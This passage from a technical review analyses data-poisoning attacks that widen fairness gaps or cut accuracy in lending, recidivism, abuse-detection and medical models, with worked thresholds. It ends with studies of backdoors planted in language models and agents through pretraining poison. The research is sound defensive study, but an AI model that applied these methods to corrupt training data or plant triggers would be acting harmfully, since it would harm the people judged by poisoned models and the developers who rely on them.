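This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Chan and Tong describe "a comparable or only slightly worse impact on accuracy" than existing methods. The largest loss from any anchoring attack in the same comparison was 14.5 points. The new attack reduced accuracy more than anchoring did in every setting except COMPAS with nearest neighbours, a method that classifies each case by the most similar training records. In that setting it also had little effect on the gap. The abstract may fit the results at smaller ε better, since Chan and Tong find comparable ranges of accuracy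 in many settings when they plot all values of ε together. When discussing the ε = 1 results, they acknowledge that their method generally loses the most accuracy.

The anchoring results help explain that loss of accuracy. Chan and Tong ran random anchoring with two rules for choosing among the 100 candidates. On COMPAS with logistic regression, keeping the most accurate candidate raised SPD by 0.155 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Keeping the most unfair candidate raised SPD by 0.608 and lowered accuracy by 13.4 points. The Proportional Fairness Attack raised SPD by 0.768 and lowered accuracy by 28.1 points. Going from 0.608 to 0.768 therefore lowered accuracy by another 14.7 points, more than the 13.4 lost in reaching 0.608. These are different attacks, so the three results don't form a single curve, but the pattern is what one would expect if an attacker runs out of decisions that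 can be reversed with little loss of accuracy.

The first two results also show how much the choice of candidate matters. With the same attack, data, model and ε, the loss of accuracy was either negligible or 13 points, depending on the candidate. This makes Tafuro and colleagues' finding about the stopping rule much less surprising.

Two results in the table don't fit the pattern. Naive Bayes on German Credit lost 41 points of accuracy while its SPD rose by only 0.273, which means much of that loss did nothing to widen the gap. Nearest neighbours on COMPAS changed very little even though half of its training data was poison, so a large ε doesn't guarantee a wide gap or a collapse in accuracy.

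### A problem with the accuracy figures

The largest loss in the table, 41.9 points for naive Bayes on COMPAS, is hard to reconcile with other researchers' results on that dataset. If the SPD ended near 1, the poisoned model's accuracy would have been close to P(Y = S), which is 50.8% in Chan and Tong's data. The clean model's accuracy would then have been about 93%.

That would be extraordinary for COMPAS. *Machine bias* (Farič and Bratko, 2025) compared predictions on this dataset from logistic regression, decision trees, the commercial COMPAS tool and human volunteers, combining new tests with earlier results. Accuracy was around 66–67% almost regardless of the method. Logistic regression scored 66.5% with two features and only 67.2% with six. The study didn't test naive Bayes and included only black and white defendants, but neither difference seems likely to explain a 26-point gap.

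The problem remains even if the SPD did not reach 1. Suppose a group has base rate p and the model predicts positive for a share r of it. If r + p is more than 1, at least r + p − 1 of the group must have both a positive prediction and a positive label, so the model is right about them. If r + p is less than 1, at least 1 − r − p of the group must have both a negative prediction and a negative label. The model's accuracy in that group therefore cannot be below |r + p − 1|.

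The SPD on COMPAS rose by 0.776, so it must have ended at 0.776 or higher. Given the group sizes and base rates in Chan and Tong's training data, any classifier with a gap that large is right at least about 31% of the time. The clean model's accuracy must then have been at least 73%, and it was that low only if the poisoned model was wrong almost as often as a model with that gap can be. A clean accuracy of 67% would mean the poisoned model was right only 25% of the time, which is impossible with that gap unless the test data were very different from the training data.

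The table might show relative changes instead of percentage points, but even then an SPD of 1 would imply a clean accuracy of 87%. A feature that revealed the outcome could make the clean model very accurate. But Chan and Tong used only eight features, and Mehrabi and colleagues list no such feature among their eight for COMPAS, which include age, prior offences and the severity of the charge. The table or the evaluation could also contain an error.

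The same question applies, though less strongly, to the other COMPAS results. At an SPD of 1, the logistic regression and decision tree figures would imply clean accuracies of 79% and 81%.

Until someone explains the discrepancy, the accuracy column is more useful for ranking attacks than for estimating how much accuracy a real attack would remove. A COMPAS model with a typical clean accuracy of 67% would lose about 16 points by the time its SPD reached 1. That is much less than 28 or 42 points, but a lender who tested the model would probably still notice it.

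### Damage that peaks at intermediate ratios

In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues attacked models that flag abusive posts on social media, which are trained on text instead of tables of loan or crime records. They assume an attacker, such as a spy working for a rival platform, who wants to make the model both less fair and less accurate.

The attack selects non-abusive posts linked to a minority group and changes their labels to "abusive". It also inserts a trigger into each post, which is a rare word or altered spelling meant to strengthen the association between the group and that label. Liang and colleagues tested the attack on 16,672 comments from Jigsaw Toxicity, where the groups are black and white, and 6,883 posts from Sexist Tweets, where they are male and female. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

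On Jigsaw Toxicity, a standard language model's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 65.2%, while its SPD rose only from 0.015 to 0.020. The accuracy of a model trained to reduce bias fell from 72.7% to 64.9%, and its SPD rose from 0.011 to 0.103. On Sexist Tweets, the bias-reducing model's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 75.2%, and its SPD rose from 0.108 to 0.192. The accuracy losses are large and the SPD gaps small compared with those in Chan and Tong's experiments, which makes sense for an attacker who wants accuracy to fall.

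Accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness on these datasets because most posts aren't abusive. A model that never flagged anything would be right about 73% of the time on Jigsaw Toxicity. The clean models were hardly more accurate than that, and the poisoned ones were clearly less accurate.

Liang and colleagues also compared the effects of poisoning different sets of posts. On Jigsaw Toxicity, relabelling non-abusive posts from the minority group gave 70.7% accuracy and an SPD of 0.112. Relabelling non-abusive posts from both groups lowered accuracy further, to 65.2%, but produced an SPD of only 0.047. As with the attacks on tabular data, the poison that lowered accuracy most did not harm fairness most.

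The amount of poison had an unusual effect. The poisoning ratio here is the share of the minority group's non-abusive posts that the attacker changes, and Liang and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1. They report that the damage to fairness grew with the ratio. Damage to accuracy was greatest at ratios of around 0.1 to 0.5 and weakened above 0.5. (They also write that both kinds of damage increase with the ratio, which can't be true over the whole range if the first description is right.)

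At a ratio of 1, every non-abusive post from the minority group is labelled abusive. Liang and colleagues suspect that, with so many flipped labels, the model more easily learns the patterns that mark abusive posts, so its performance improves. They didn't test this explanation, but the result still shows that adding poison doesn't always reduce accuracy further. The exact turning point is also uncertain because it depends on the type of model and the chosen ratio.

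### Flipping every label in one group

An experiment on chest scans corrupted a larger share of a group's labels than any of the other experiments. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) used data from the National Lung Screening Trial to predict whether a patient would have lung cancer within one or two years. A pretrained model summarised each scan as a list of 1,408 numbers, called an embedding, and they based their predictions on these embeddings.

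A simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the embeddings with 99.4% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues made a second version from which sex and age were harder to infer, which reduced the accuracy to 64.7%, not much better than always guessing "male". They then flipped 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the cancer labels for only one sex and trained a model on each version.

With the original embeddings, the equal opportunity difference rose to nearly 1 as more male labels were flipped. With the altered embeddings, it never exceeded 0.046 in the one-year task. The pattern was the same when female labels were flipped, and in the two-year task. The attack evidently depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart.

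Zheng and colleagues report accuracy only for models trained on clean labels, which was 98.6% on the one-year task. If every male training label were flipped and the model learned to reproduce those labels, it would be wrong about nearly all the men, who account for 59.6% of the test scans, and right about nearly all the women. Its accuracy would then be roughly 41%.

The results for the altered embeddings are harder to interpret than they look. Men account for 59.2% of the training scans, so flipping all their labels makes most of the labels in the dataset wrong. A model that couldn't distinguish men from women would be trained on data in which most healthy patients are labelled as having cancer, so it might predict cancer for almost everyone. Its equal opportunity difference would be close to 0 because it would treat both sexes alike, even though it would be wrong about nearly every patient.

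Flipping all the female labels would corrupt only 40.8% of the training data, so the model might stay accurate because most labels would still be correct. The equal opportunity difference could be near 0 whether or not it does, so a stable difference under attack is weak evidence that a model is still usable. Without accuracy figures, this experiment can't show a successful defence against poisoning as a whole.

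### Which results can be compared

Attacks are easiest to compare within the same paper, where the data, models and test sets are the same. Comparisons across papers are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size. The scales used by Mehrabi and colleagues and by Chan and Tong are the closest to each other. Their SPD results are broadly comparable, but the figures that each paper calls EOD are not.

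The table shows each study's measure of poison, converted where possible to a share of all training data. Liang and colleagues don't give the size of the minority group, so only an upper limit is available for their study.

| Study | How it measures poison | Share of all training data | Reasonable comparison | Comparison to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solans and colleagues | Percentage of samples | 16.7% or 20% at the turning point, depending on the definition | White-box and black-box trends on COMPAS | Treating 20% as a turning point for other attacks |
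| Mehrabi and colleagues | ε from 0.1 to 1 | 9.1% to 50% | Attacks at the same ε and λ | Accuracy losses at different values of λ |
| Chan and Tong | ε up to 1 | Up to 50% | Rankings of attacks on the same model and dataset | Exact accuracy losses on COMPAS with other papers' |
| Liang and colleagues | Share of the minority group's non-abusive posts | Below 73% (Jigsaw Toxicity) or 83% (Sexist Tweets), even at a ratio of 1 | Ratios within one dataset | Their ratio of 0.5 with ε = 0.5 |
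| Zheng and colleagues | Share of one sex's labels | Up to 59.2% for men and 40.8% for women | Gaps with original and altered embeddings | Any comparison of accuracy under poisoning |

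## Overfitting and instability in the poisoned model

An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Three different problems can make a poisoned model fail on clean test cases, and only one of them is overfitting in the usual sense.

The model may memorise the injected samples. A flexible lending model could learn to classify one odd record from a broker as a default and still classify most similar applicants as before. Alternatively, it may learn the general pattern in the poison, such as "people in group B default", and apply it to everyone. With this misdirected fitting, the model would do well on new records from the attacker but fail on genuine applicants, who don't follow the pattern. The model may also be unstable, meaning that a few more or slightly different poisoned records would have produced a very different model.

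Accuracy on clean test data can fall in all three cases. Four measurements are needed to distinguish memorisation from misdirected fitting, including accuracy on held-out poisoned samples, which the attacker makes in the same way as the poisoned training samples but leaves out of training.

| | Poisoned training samples | Clean training samples | Held-out poisoned samples | Clean test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
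| Model ignores the poison | Low | High | Low | High |
| Memorisation | High | High | Low | Lower than on clean training samples |
| Misdirected fitting | High | Low | High | Low |

To detect instability, a researcher has to train several models on slightly different poisoned data and compare them, because a single model's metrics don't show it.

### How the poison gains weight

Training usually minimises a loss averaged over all the samples. If poison makes up a share α of them, then

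training loss = (1 − α) × clean loss + α × poison loss.

The poison's weight relative to the clean data is α/(1 − α), which equals the poison ratio ε. At ε = 0.1 the clean data count ten times as much as the poison, and at ε = 1 the two count equally.

Suppose the attacker keeps adding the same kind of poison, and training always finds the model with the lowest total loss. As α grows, the poison loss gets more weight, so it can only fall or stay level. The clean loss can only rise or stay level, because if it fell too, the new model would already have had a lower total loss at the smaller α.

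This is consistent with the partial recovery in accuracy that Liang and colleagues saw at high poisoning ratios. Their attacker relabelled existing posts, so the clean data shrank and changed as the poisoned share grew. Accuracy can also improve while the loss gets worse.

The clean loss rises less when one model can fit both the clean and the poisoned samples. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned samples carry a trigger that clean samples lack, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the model can learn one rule for images with the patch and another for the rest. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that such attacks on a dataset of handwritten digits changed clean accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points, while the trigger worked almost every time. An attacker who wants a lender to treat genuine applicants unequally can't rely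 on a trigger, because those applicants' records don't contain it. The poisoned records have to resemble the genuine ones, so the labels of the two conflict.

### Contradictory and duplicated records

Suppose 100 genuine applicants from group B have identical records, and 70 of them repaid. Any model must give all 100 the same answer, and the most accurate answer is "approve", which is right 70 times. An attacker now adds k copies of the record with the label "defaulted". The training data then contain 70 repayments and 30 + k defaults for the same input, so "refuse" fits the training data better once k is above 40.

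The estimated chance of repayment, 70/(100 + k), falls smoothly as the attacker adds copies, but the decision changes abruptly. With 39 copies the model approves all 100 applicants, and with 41 it refuses them all, so its accuracy on this set drops from 70% to 30%.

In general, if a share q of the identical applicants repaid, and q is above one half, flipping the decision takes more than 2q − 1 poisoned copies per genuine record. The accuracy lost by reversing a decision was also 2q − 1. Borderline applicants therefore take little poison to flip, and flipping them loses little accuracy. If all 100 applicants had repaid, the attacker would need more than 100 copies.

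No model can fit both labels when the inputs are identical. If the poisoned records listed an income one dollar higher, a deep decision tree could memorise them by splitting on that dollar, and the genuine applicants would keep their approvals. Logistic regression has a single weight for income, so it can't treat one dollar as decisive without also changing its decisions about everyone with a higher income. It has to compromise between the two labels, and its decision flips at about the same point as when the inputs are identical.

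Each copy of a record adds the same term to the total loss, so k copies have exactly the same effect as one record with weight k. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, use this to simplify their attack. They estimate how much a candidate record would widen the fairness gap by calculating what would happen if every poisoned record were a copy of it. The anchoring attacks that Chan and Tong tested also duplicate the records they add.

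The extra weight gets past some ordinary protections against memorisation. A decision tree that requires at least 20 records in every branch can still isolate a strange record if there are 20 copies of it. Copies can also hide memorisation from the test meant to detect it. If a researcher splits the poisoned samples at random, copies of the same record end up in both the training and test sets, and a model that has memorised the record will score well on the held-out poison.

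### Why naive Bayes can end up sorting people by group

Chan and Tong's theorem about naive Bayes is a clear case of misdirected fitting. For a person in group s with features x₁, x₂ and so on, naive Bayes calculates a score for each label y and picks the higher:

score(y) = P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × P(x₁ | Y = y) × P(x₂ | Y = y) × …

In the theorem, every poisoned record from group A is labeled "repaid" and every one from group B "defaulted". The proof divides the score for the label that matches a person's group by the score for the other label, then tracks each factor of this ratio as the amount of poison grows. The attacker balances the two labels, so the P(Y = y) terms cancel. Almost everyone labeled "repaid" eventually belongs to group A, and almost everyone labeled "defaulted" to group B, so the group factor grows without limit. The attacker also makes the other features equally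 common under both labels in the long run, which can be done by picking their values at random. Their factor therefore approaches 1, and the prediction ends up depending only on group membership.

Suppose the lender's 1,000 records contain 300 repayers and 200 defaulters in group A, and 200 repayers and 300 defaulters in group B. Besides group, the only feature is whether the borrower missed a payment, which 10% of repayers and 60% of defaulters did in both groups. The attacker adds equal numbers of group A repayers and group B defaulters, and half of the added records in each group have a missed payment.

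| Poisoned records | ε | Whom the model approves | SPD | Accuracy on genuine records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Everyone without a missed payment | 0.10 | 75% |
| 202 | 0.20 | Group A without a missed payment | 0.70 | 69% |
| 434 | 0.43 | Everyone in group A | 1 | 60% |

The table shows the model just after each change in its decisions. Raising the SPD from 0.10 to 0.70 lowers accuracy by six points, and raising it from 0.70 to 1.00 lowers accuracy by another nine.

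This model can look overfitted, even though it consists of a handful of probabilities, too few to memorise individual records. At ε = 1 it is right about every poisoned record and 60% of the genuine ones, so its training accuracy is 80%, up from 75% before the attack. On clean test data it would score about 60%. Higher training accuracy with lower test accuracy is the usual sign of overfitting, but this model would also be right about every new poisoned record, which a model that had memorised its training data would not be.

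The theorem assumes unlimited poison, but 434 records are enough in the example because they only have to outweigh one fairly weak feature. A model with dozens of informative features could require far more. The experiments also used Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a bell curve to each feature instead of counting how often each value occurs, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

Chan and Tong use relabelled real records in their main attack, rather than records with random features, because real records weaken the link between features and label more efficiently. In their comparison on naive Bayes, real records produced much wider fairness gaps than random ones, with similar or larger losses of accuracy.

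### Memorisation in other experiments

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after replacing some of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. They averaged ten runs at each noise level.

| Wrong labels | Best clean test accuracy during training | Clean test accuracy at the end | Final training accuracy, counting wrong labels as correct |
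|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.3% |

Clean test accuracy peaked within about six passes through the data. The network began memorising the wrong labels after ten to twelve passes, and its test accuracy kept falling. Baygorrea and Gomes also gave the test images new wrong labels of the same kind, and the network's predictions carried almost no information about those labels. This result, which corresponds to the "held-out poisoned samples" column in the first table, supports the explanation that the network was memorising.

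When every training label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, although guessing would have given 10%. A network can't score that far below chance unless it has learned something about the digits, in this case which digit each image was not. So the network memorised its training labels and also learned a misleading rule that it applied to new images. With only two classes, a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one, and a model can learn fully reversed labels as easily as correct ones.

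Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found that networks that classify photographs also learn general structure first and memorise later, including when the wrong labels are mistakes made by human annotators. They measured roughly how many different directions the training examples pull the network's last layer in. The peak number of directions rose from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60% of labels wrong, which fits the idea that each random mistake needs its own correction. Poison that follows one pattern would presumably pull in far fewer directions, but they did not test that.

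Networks don't always learn the real task before they memorise bad samples. In the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones and quickly reached 100% training accuracy. Their test accuracy improved substantially only later. A model that has memorised bad samples can therefore still learn the real task.

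All these experiments used random or accidental errors, whereas an attacker's samples usually share a pattern. Work on availability attacks, which make a dataset useless for training by adding tiny changes to its images, suggests that such a pattern matters. Yu (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that a simple linear rule could predict the labels almost perfectly from the added changes alone. Models learned this shortcut and neglected the real content of the images. Artificial changes built to have the same property worked as well as optimised ones and took seconds rather than dozens of hours to make. This is another case of misdirected fitting, in which the added changes play the role that group membership plays in Chan and Tong's attack.

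Overfitting also depends on the type of model. Decision trees and nearest neighbours can memorise many individual poisoned records, but logistic regression on Chan and Tong's COMPAS data can't, because it has about ten adjustable numbers and 5,771 clean records to fit.

### What the fairness studies measured

Solans et al. and Chan and Tong report accuracy on test data but not separately on the poisoned and clean training samples. Their results show that accuracy fell, but not that overfitting caused it. For the logistic regression and naive Bayes results, misdirected fitting is the more likely explanation.

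Chang and colleagues measured accuracy on clean and poisoned training data separately, using logistic regression on COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary models classified almost none of the poisoned samples correctly, so they had neither memorised the poison nor adopted its pattern. Models trained to be fair classified up to almost 40% of the poisoned samples correctly, and their accuracy on clean training data fell as the amount of poison increased. This looks like the beginning of misdirected fitting, but it is hard to be sure without held-out poisoned samples.

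He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Poisoning*, argue that most poisoning attacks are easy to notice because the model does much better in training than on validation data, the labelled cases developers hold back for checking. They use this to motivate their own attack, but their tables don't include training accuracy, so they haven't measured the gap. The gap would also depend on where the validation data come from. The naive Bayes model at ε = 1 would score 80% in training and about 60% on clean validation data, but if the lender took its validation data from the same poisoned pool, the model would score 80% there too.

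One poisoning attack aims to keep accuracy close to normal while making the model fragile. The loss stays low at each training image but rises steeply around it, so slight noise in an image can change the prediction. In one test on photographs, random noise lowered a clean network's accuracy from 89% to 80% and a poisoned network's from 75% to 45%. The poisoned network was 14 points less accurate before any noise was added, which a developer would probably notice. On a different set of photographs, the attack lowered accuracy by at most one point. The attack makes the model sensitive to changes in its inputs after training, which is different from sensitivity to changes in the poison.

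### Why poisoned models can be erratic

An attacker who designs poison against a surrogate model is predicting how the real model will respond. If the target is a different kind of model, a step that widens the fairness gap in the surrogate may have little effect on the target, or may mostly reduce its accuracy. These prediction errors probably matter more as the share of poison grows, which would help explain why the black-box attack by Solans and colleagues became noisy beyond about 20% poison. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and Chan and Tong leave the effect of a mismatched surrogate to future work.

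In a comparison with older availability attacks, He and colleagues showed how much the target can matter. They tested one of these attacks at three strengths on photographs of house numbers.

| Target network | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| ResNet18 | 91% | 17% | 42% |
| ResNet50 | 89% | 46% | 32% |

The figures are accuracy on clean images. The attack barely affected VGG16 at any strength, while ResNet18 did worst at the middle strength. The table gives no error ranges, so some of the differences may be chance, but a fall to 17% is too large to dismiss as chance. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works on keeping or removing information from models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) likewise say that availability attacks are often fragile under common training methods. Some attackers design the poison against several surrogate models at once so that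 it transfers better to other models.

The attacker's search method adds more variation. Adjusting many poison records together takes a lot of computation, so a faster method adds them one at a time and never revises the earlier ones. Solans and colleagues point out that a record chosen early may no longer be a good one once later records have changed the model. The search can also stall if it starts in a region where small changes to a record don't affect the model. Two runs with the same budget can therefore end with different poison.

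Small groups make the results noisier still. At ε = 0.1, an attacker could add 577 records to Chan and Tong's COMPAS data. If they all described people in the smaller group, which has 1,095 genuine records, the poison ratio within that group would be 0.53. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives an extreme example from a system that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks (0.5% of the training data) as cars made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks were only about 3% of the data.

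Measurements of how a model treats a small group are also imprecise. The smaller gender group in German Credit has only about two dozen positive cases, so chance alone would typically move a true positive rate near 50% by about ten points from one test set to another. Larger datasets can have the same problem. Across Chang and colleagues' 100 runs on COMPAS, an ordinary model's equalized odds difference averaged 0.21 without any attack, with a standard deviation of 0.07. One of their attacks on accuracy raised the average to 0.26, an increase of less than one standard deviation, so a single run could easily have missed the effect or exaggerated it.

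The share of poisoned data can be a poor guide to its effect even when the results are repeatable. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of backdoors in digit recognition, adding clean digits lowered the share of poison but gave the model a backdoor on kinds of digit the attacker had never poisoned. The clean examples apparently helped the model link the trigger to the wrong answer.

A sudden change can also be consistent across runs. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a classifier still caught every attack in the test set after researchers relabelled 10% of the attacks in its training data as harmless. At 15%, which took only 57 more wrong labels, it missed 38.7% of the test attacks, and every run reached the same degraded solution.

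## Whether there is a threshold share of poison

The sudden jump between 10% and 15% in the network-intrusion test raises the question of whether models in general break down at some fixed share of poison. A "threshold" could be the least poison that changes fairness at all, the least that makes training produce a model the attacker has chosen, the share at which accuracy starts to fall faster, or the share beyond which no training method can guarantee a good result. These can differ widely, even for the same data.

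### The least poison that changes fairness

Two poisoned records can be enough to change a model's decision. If 50 of 99 identical applicants in group B repaid, the most accurate decision is to approve them all. After an attacker adds two defaults, only 50 of 101 repaid, and the most accurate decision on the poisoned data is to refuse them all. Any higher minimum depends on extra assumptions about the attack or the training.

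Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, derive such a minimum for one kind of attack on neural networks. The target network turns each person's record into a list of numbers that should contain no information about the sensitive attribute, so that any classifier using the list will treat the groups alike. The attacker alters the features of some training records so that the list reveals people's groups again. The poison share α has to satisfy

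α ≥ c + ηCσ² / (2n‖∇U‖²) + ηC/2.

Here U is the attacker's loss, which falls as the groups become easier to tell apart.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the required share |
|---|---|---|
| c | A small constant, such as 0.0001, which ensures that each training step makes some progress | Raises it slightly |
| η | The learning rate, or step size (Liu and colleagues call it α) | Larger steps raise it |
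| C | How quickly the slopes of the losses can change as the network's weights move | Faster changes raise it |
| σ | How much one record's pull on the weights can vary at random | More noise raises it |
| n | The batch size, or number of records in each step | Larger batches lower it |
| ‖∇U‖ | How steeply U changes with the weights | A steeper slope lowers it |

The formula makes three assumptions. First, the slopes of the attacker's loss and the network's own loss change at a rate of at most C. Second, the network is already well trained on clean data, so the pulls of the clean records are random and average zero. Third, the attacker has designed the poison so well that each poisoned record pulls, on average, in exactly the direction the attacker wants.

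As an invented example, suppose η is 0.001, C is 10, the batch size is 64 and σ² is 640 times ‖∇U‖². The three terms are then 0.0001, 0.05 and 0.005, so the required share is about 5.5%. Halving the batch size raises it to 10.5%, which is why Liu and colleagues suggest smaller batches as a defence. In the real tests, the attack altered 5% to 15% of the training data.

The formula is better read as an amount of poison that is sure to work under its assumptions than as a minimum, which is how Liu and colleagues present it. C is a worst case, so less poison can be enough if the slopes change more slowly than C allows. The required share also shrinks towards c as the learning rate falls, and many developers lower it during training. The pulls of the clean records average zero only at the start. Once the poison has moved the weights, the clean records pull them back, so the formula describes whether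 an attack gets started, not how wide the gap becomes.

More poison did not always help the attacker in the tests. Against one network trained on German Credit, some anchoring attacks succeeded with poison equal to 10% of the training data but failed with 15%.

### The least poison that produces a chosen model

An attacker might want training to end at one particular set of weights. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, work out when this is possible. Training settles where the pulls of all the records balance, so the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data at the target weights. In logistic regression, one poisoned record can push the weights outwards, away from zero, by at most about 0.278 on their scale. If the average clean record pulls them back towards zero by G, the attacker needs a poison ratio of at least

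τ = G / 0.278.

In the lender's 1,000 records, 60% of the labels match the person's group. The target model uses only group membership, approving everyone in group A and refusing everyone in group B. The threshold depends on the target model's confidence in its predictions.

| Probability of repayment given to group A, and of default to group B | Poison ratio needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 55% | Any amount above 0 |
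| 70% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.37 |

All four models make the same decisions, with an SPD of 1 and 60% accuracy. The threshold therefore depends on which weights the attacker targets, even when the resulting decisions are the same. The figures also assume that the attacker can enter any feature values, however large. Limits on those values can only make the target harder to reach. In linear regression with a squared-error loss, a single record's influence has no upper limit, so any amount of poison can reach any target and there is no threshold.

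Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, consider an attacker who can change recorded labels and group memberships but no other features. The lender chooses the most accurate model whose true positive rates are equal on the training data, and the model does not use group membership as an input. The attacker wants to undo the fairness constraint, so that training produces the model that would be most accurate without it. If there is only one such model, the smallest share of records the attacker has to change is

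|ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s).

Repaying applicants in group A who were refused make up a share p of all records, and those who were approved make up a share q. The corresponding shares for group B are r and s.

Suppose the lender's original model, tested on 200 applicants, is the most accurate one available. Then p is 3%, q is 27%, r is 6% and s is 14%, and the formula gives 2.9%, or about six records. The attacker would record six of the twelve group B repayers whom the model wrongly refuses as group A. In the altered data, the true positive rate is then about 82% in both groups, so the model passes the lender's fairness test. For real applicants, the rate is still 90% in group A and 70% in group B.

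This attack doesn't lower accuracy, because it leads the lender to the most accurate model. It also needs less poison when one group is small. If group B had only ten applicants and the same approval rates, changing less than 1% of the records would be enough. For other target models, the formula gives only a lower limit, since the attacker may also have to make the target look more accurate than the alternatives.

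### When accuracy starts to fall faster

The amount of poison limits how much accuracy can fall. Suppose the lender's training method picks whichever available model makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, and an attacker adds 200 records to the 1,000 genuine ones. The model that is most accurate on the genuine records makes at most 200 mistakes on the poison. Any model chosen over it can therefore make at most 200 more mistakes on the genuine records, so accuracy falls by at most 20 percentage points. In general, the loss of accuracy is at most ε if the dataset is large enough that chance doesn't matter.

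Within that limit, accuracy needn't fall faster as poison increases. One case is the earlier example, in which the probability of repayment ranges evenly from 0 to 1, with a model that can decide about each kind of applicant separately. For each genuine applicant, the poison needed to reverse a decision equals the accuracy lost by reversing it. An efficient attacker reaches an SPD of 0.2 at ε = 0.01, 0.5 at ε = 0.0625 and 1 at ε = 0.25. Accuracy falls by 1, 6.25 and 25 points, a constant rate of one point for each 0.01 of ε. It falls faster only in relation to SPD, because each further increase of the same size takes more poison than the last.

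It also follows that, for this kind of training, reaching an SPD of 1 requires a poison ratio of at least the clean accuracy minus P(Y = S). This minimum is 0.25 in the example, about 0.16 for a COMPAS model with a clean accuracy of 67%, and 0.5 for a perfect model and two groups with base rates of 50%.

Most real training methods minimise a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes. In a smooth loss, one extreme record can outweigh many ordinary ones, so accuracy can fall by much more than ε. Lu and colleagues attacked logistic regression on handwritten digits, aiming only to reduce accuracy.

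| Poison ratio | Accuracy lost, any feature values | Accuracy lost, values within the clean range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 points | 11 points |
| 0.1 | 64 points | 27 points |
| 1 | 67 points | 29 points |

Accuracy fell fastest at low ε and had almost levelled off by ε = 0.1. The threshold τ for reaching the attacker's target weights was 1.15, so most of the accuracy loss occurred with far less poison than the attacker needed to reach the target. A reachability threshold is therefore a poor guide to when a model stops being useful.

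### When no method can guarantee a good result

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, give the attacker a randomly chosen share α of the records to replace with anything. They prove that for every training method there is some problem on which it does badly at least half the time. Compared with the best available model, its error is higher by at least α/(1 − α), and its SPD is higher by at least

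α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α)),

where P₀ and P₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. The increases stop growing once the increase in SPD reaches 1.

The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare kinds of people. The attacker adds records typical of whichever population isn't real, so the poisoned data look the same in both cases. A model that is right for one population is wrong for the other, and collecting more data doesn't help to tell which one is real.

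| Smaller group's share of people | Increase in SPD at 5% poison | Poison share at which the increase reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 33% |
| 19% (as in COMPAS) | 0.17 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 15% |
| 2% | 1 | 3.8% |

No amount of poison is safe in these problems, and the damage grows steadily from zero. The problems are artificial, with only two models to choose between, so the table doesn't predict what 5% poison would do to a real COMPAS model. Konstantinov and Lampert also describe training methods that, on any problem with enough data, keep the damage within a constant factor of these limits.

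Another of their theorems shows that an attacker can force the SPD up by at least α/(2P₀), to a maximum of 1, while the chosen model remains as accurate as any available. If the smaller group makes up 10% of people, 5% poison adds at least 0.25 and 20% poison adds 1. An SPD of 1 still limits a model's accuracy, but in the problems this theorem covers, the fairer model is no more accurate.

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner can protect its accuracy better if it may decide some cases at random. If the lender requires equal approval rates, the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to α. If it requires equal true positive rates, the loss is at most proportional to √α, so cutting the poison from 4% to 1% only halves that limit. If it requires both error rates to be equal, no method can prevent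 a substantial loss on some problems. These results require the model to be fair on the poisoned data, so a fairness gap may remain between groups of genuine applicants.

### Whether the share or the number matters

Some attacks on language models work with a share far smaller than any of those above. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

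Anthropic limits this finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI agents run an attacker's command. They used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents contained, or 0.1% of the training text. With a rare trigger, their largest model ran the command for 10.5% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing a company's name, success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest.

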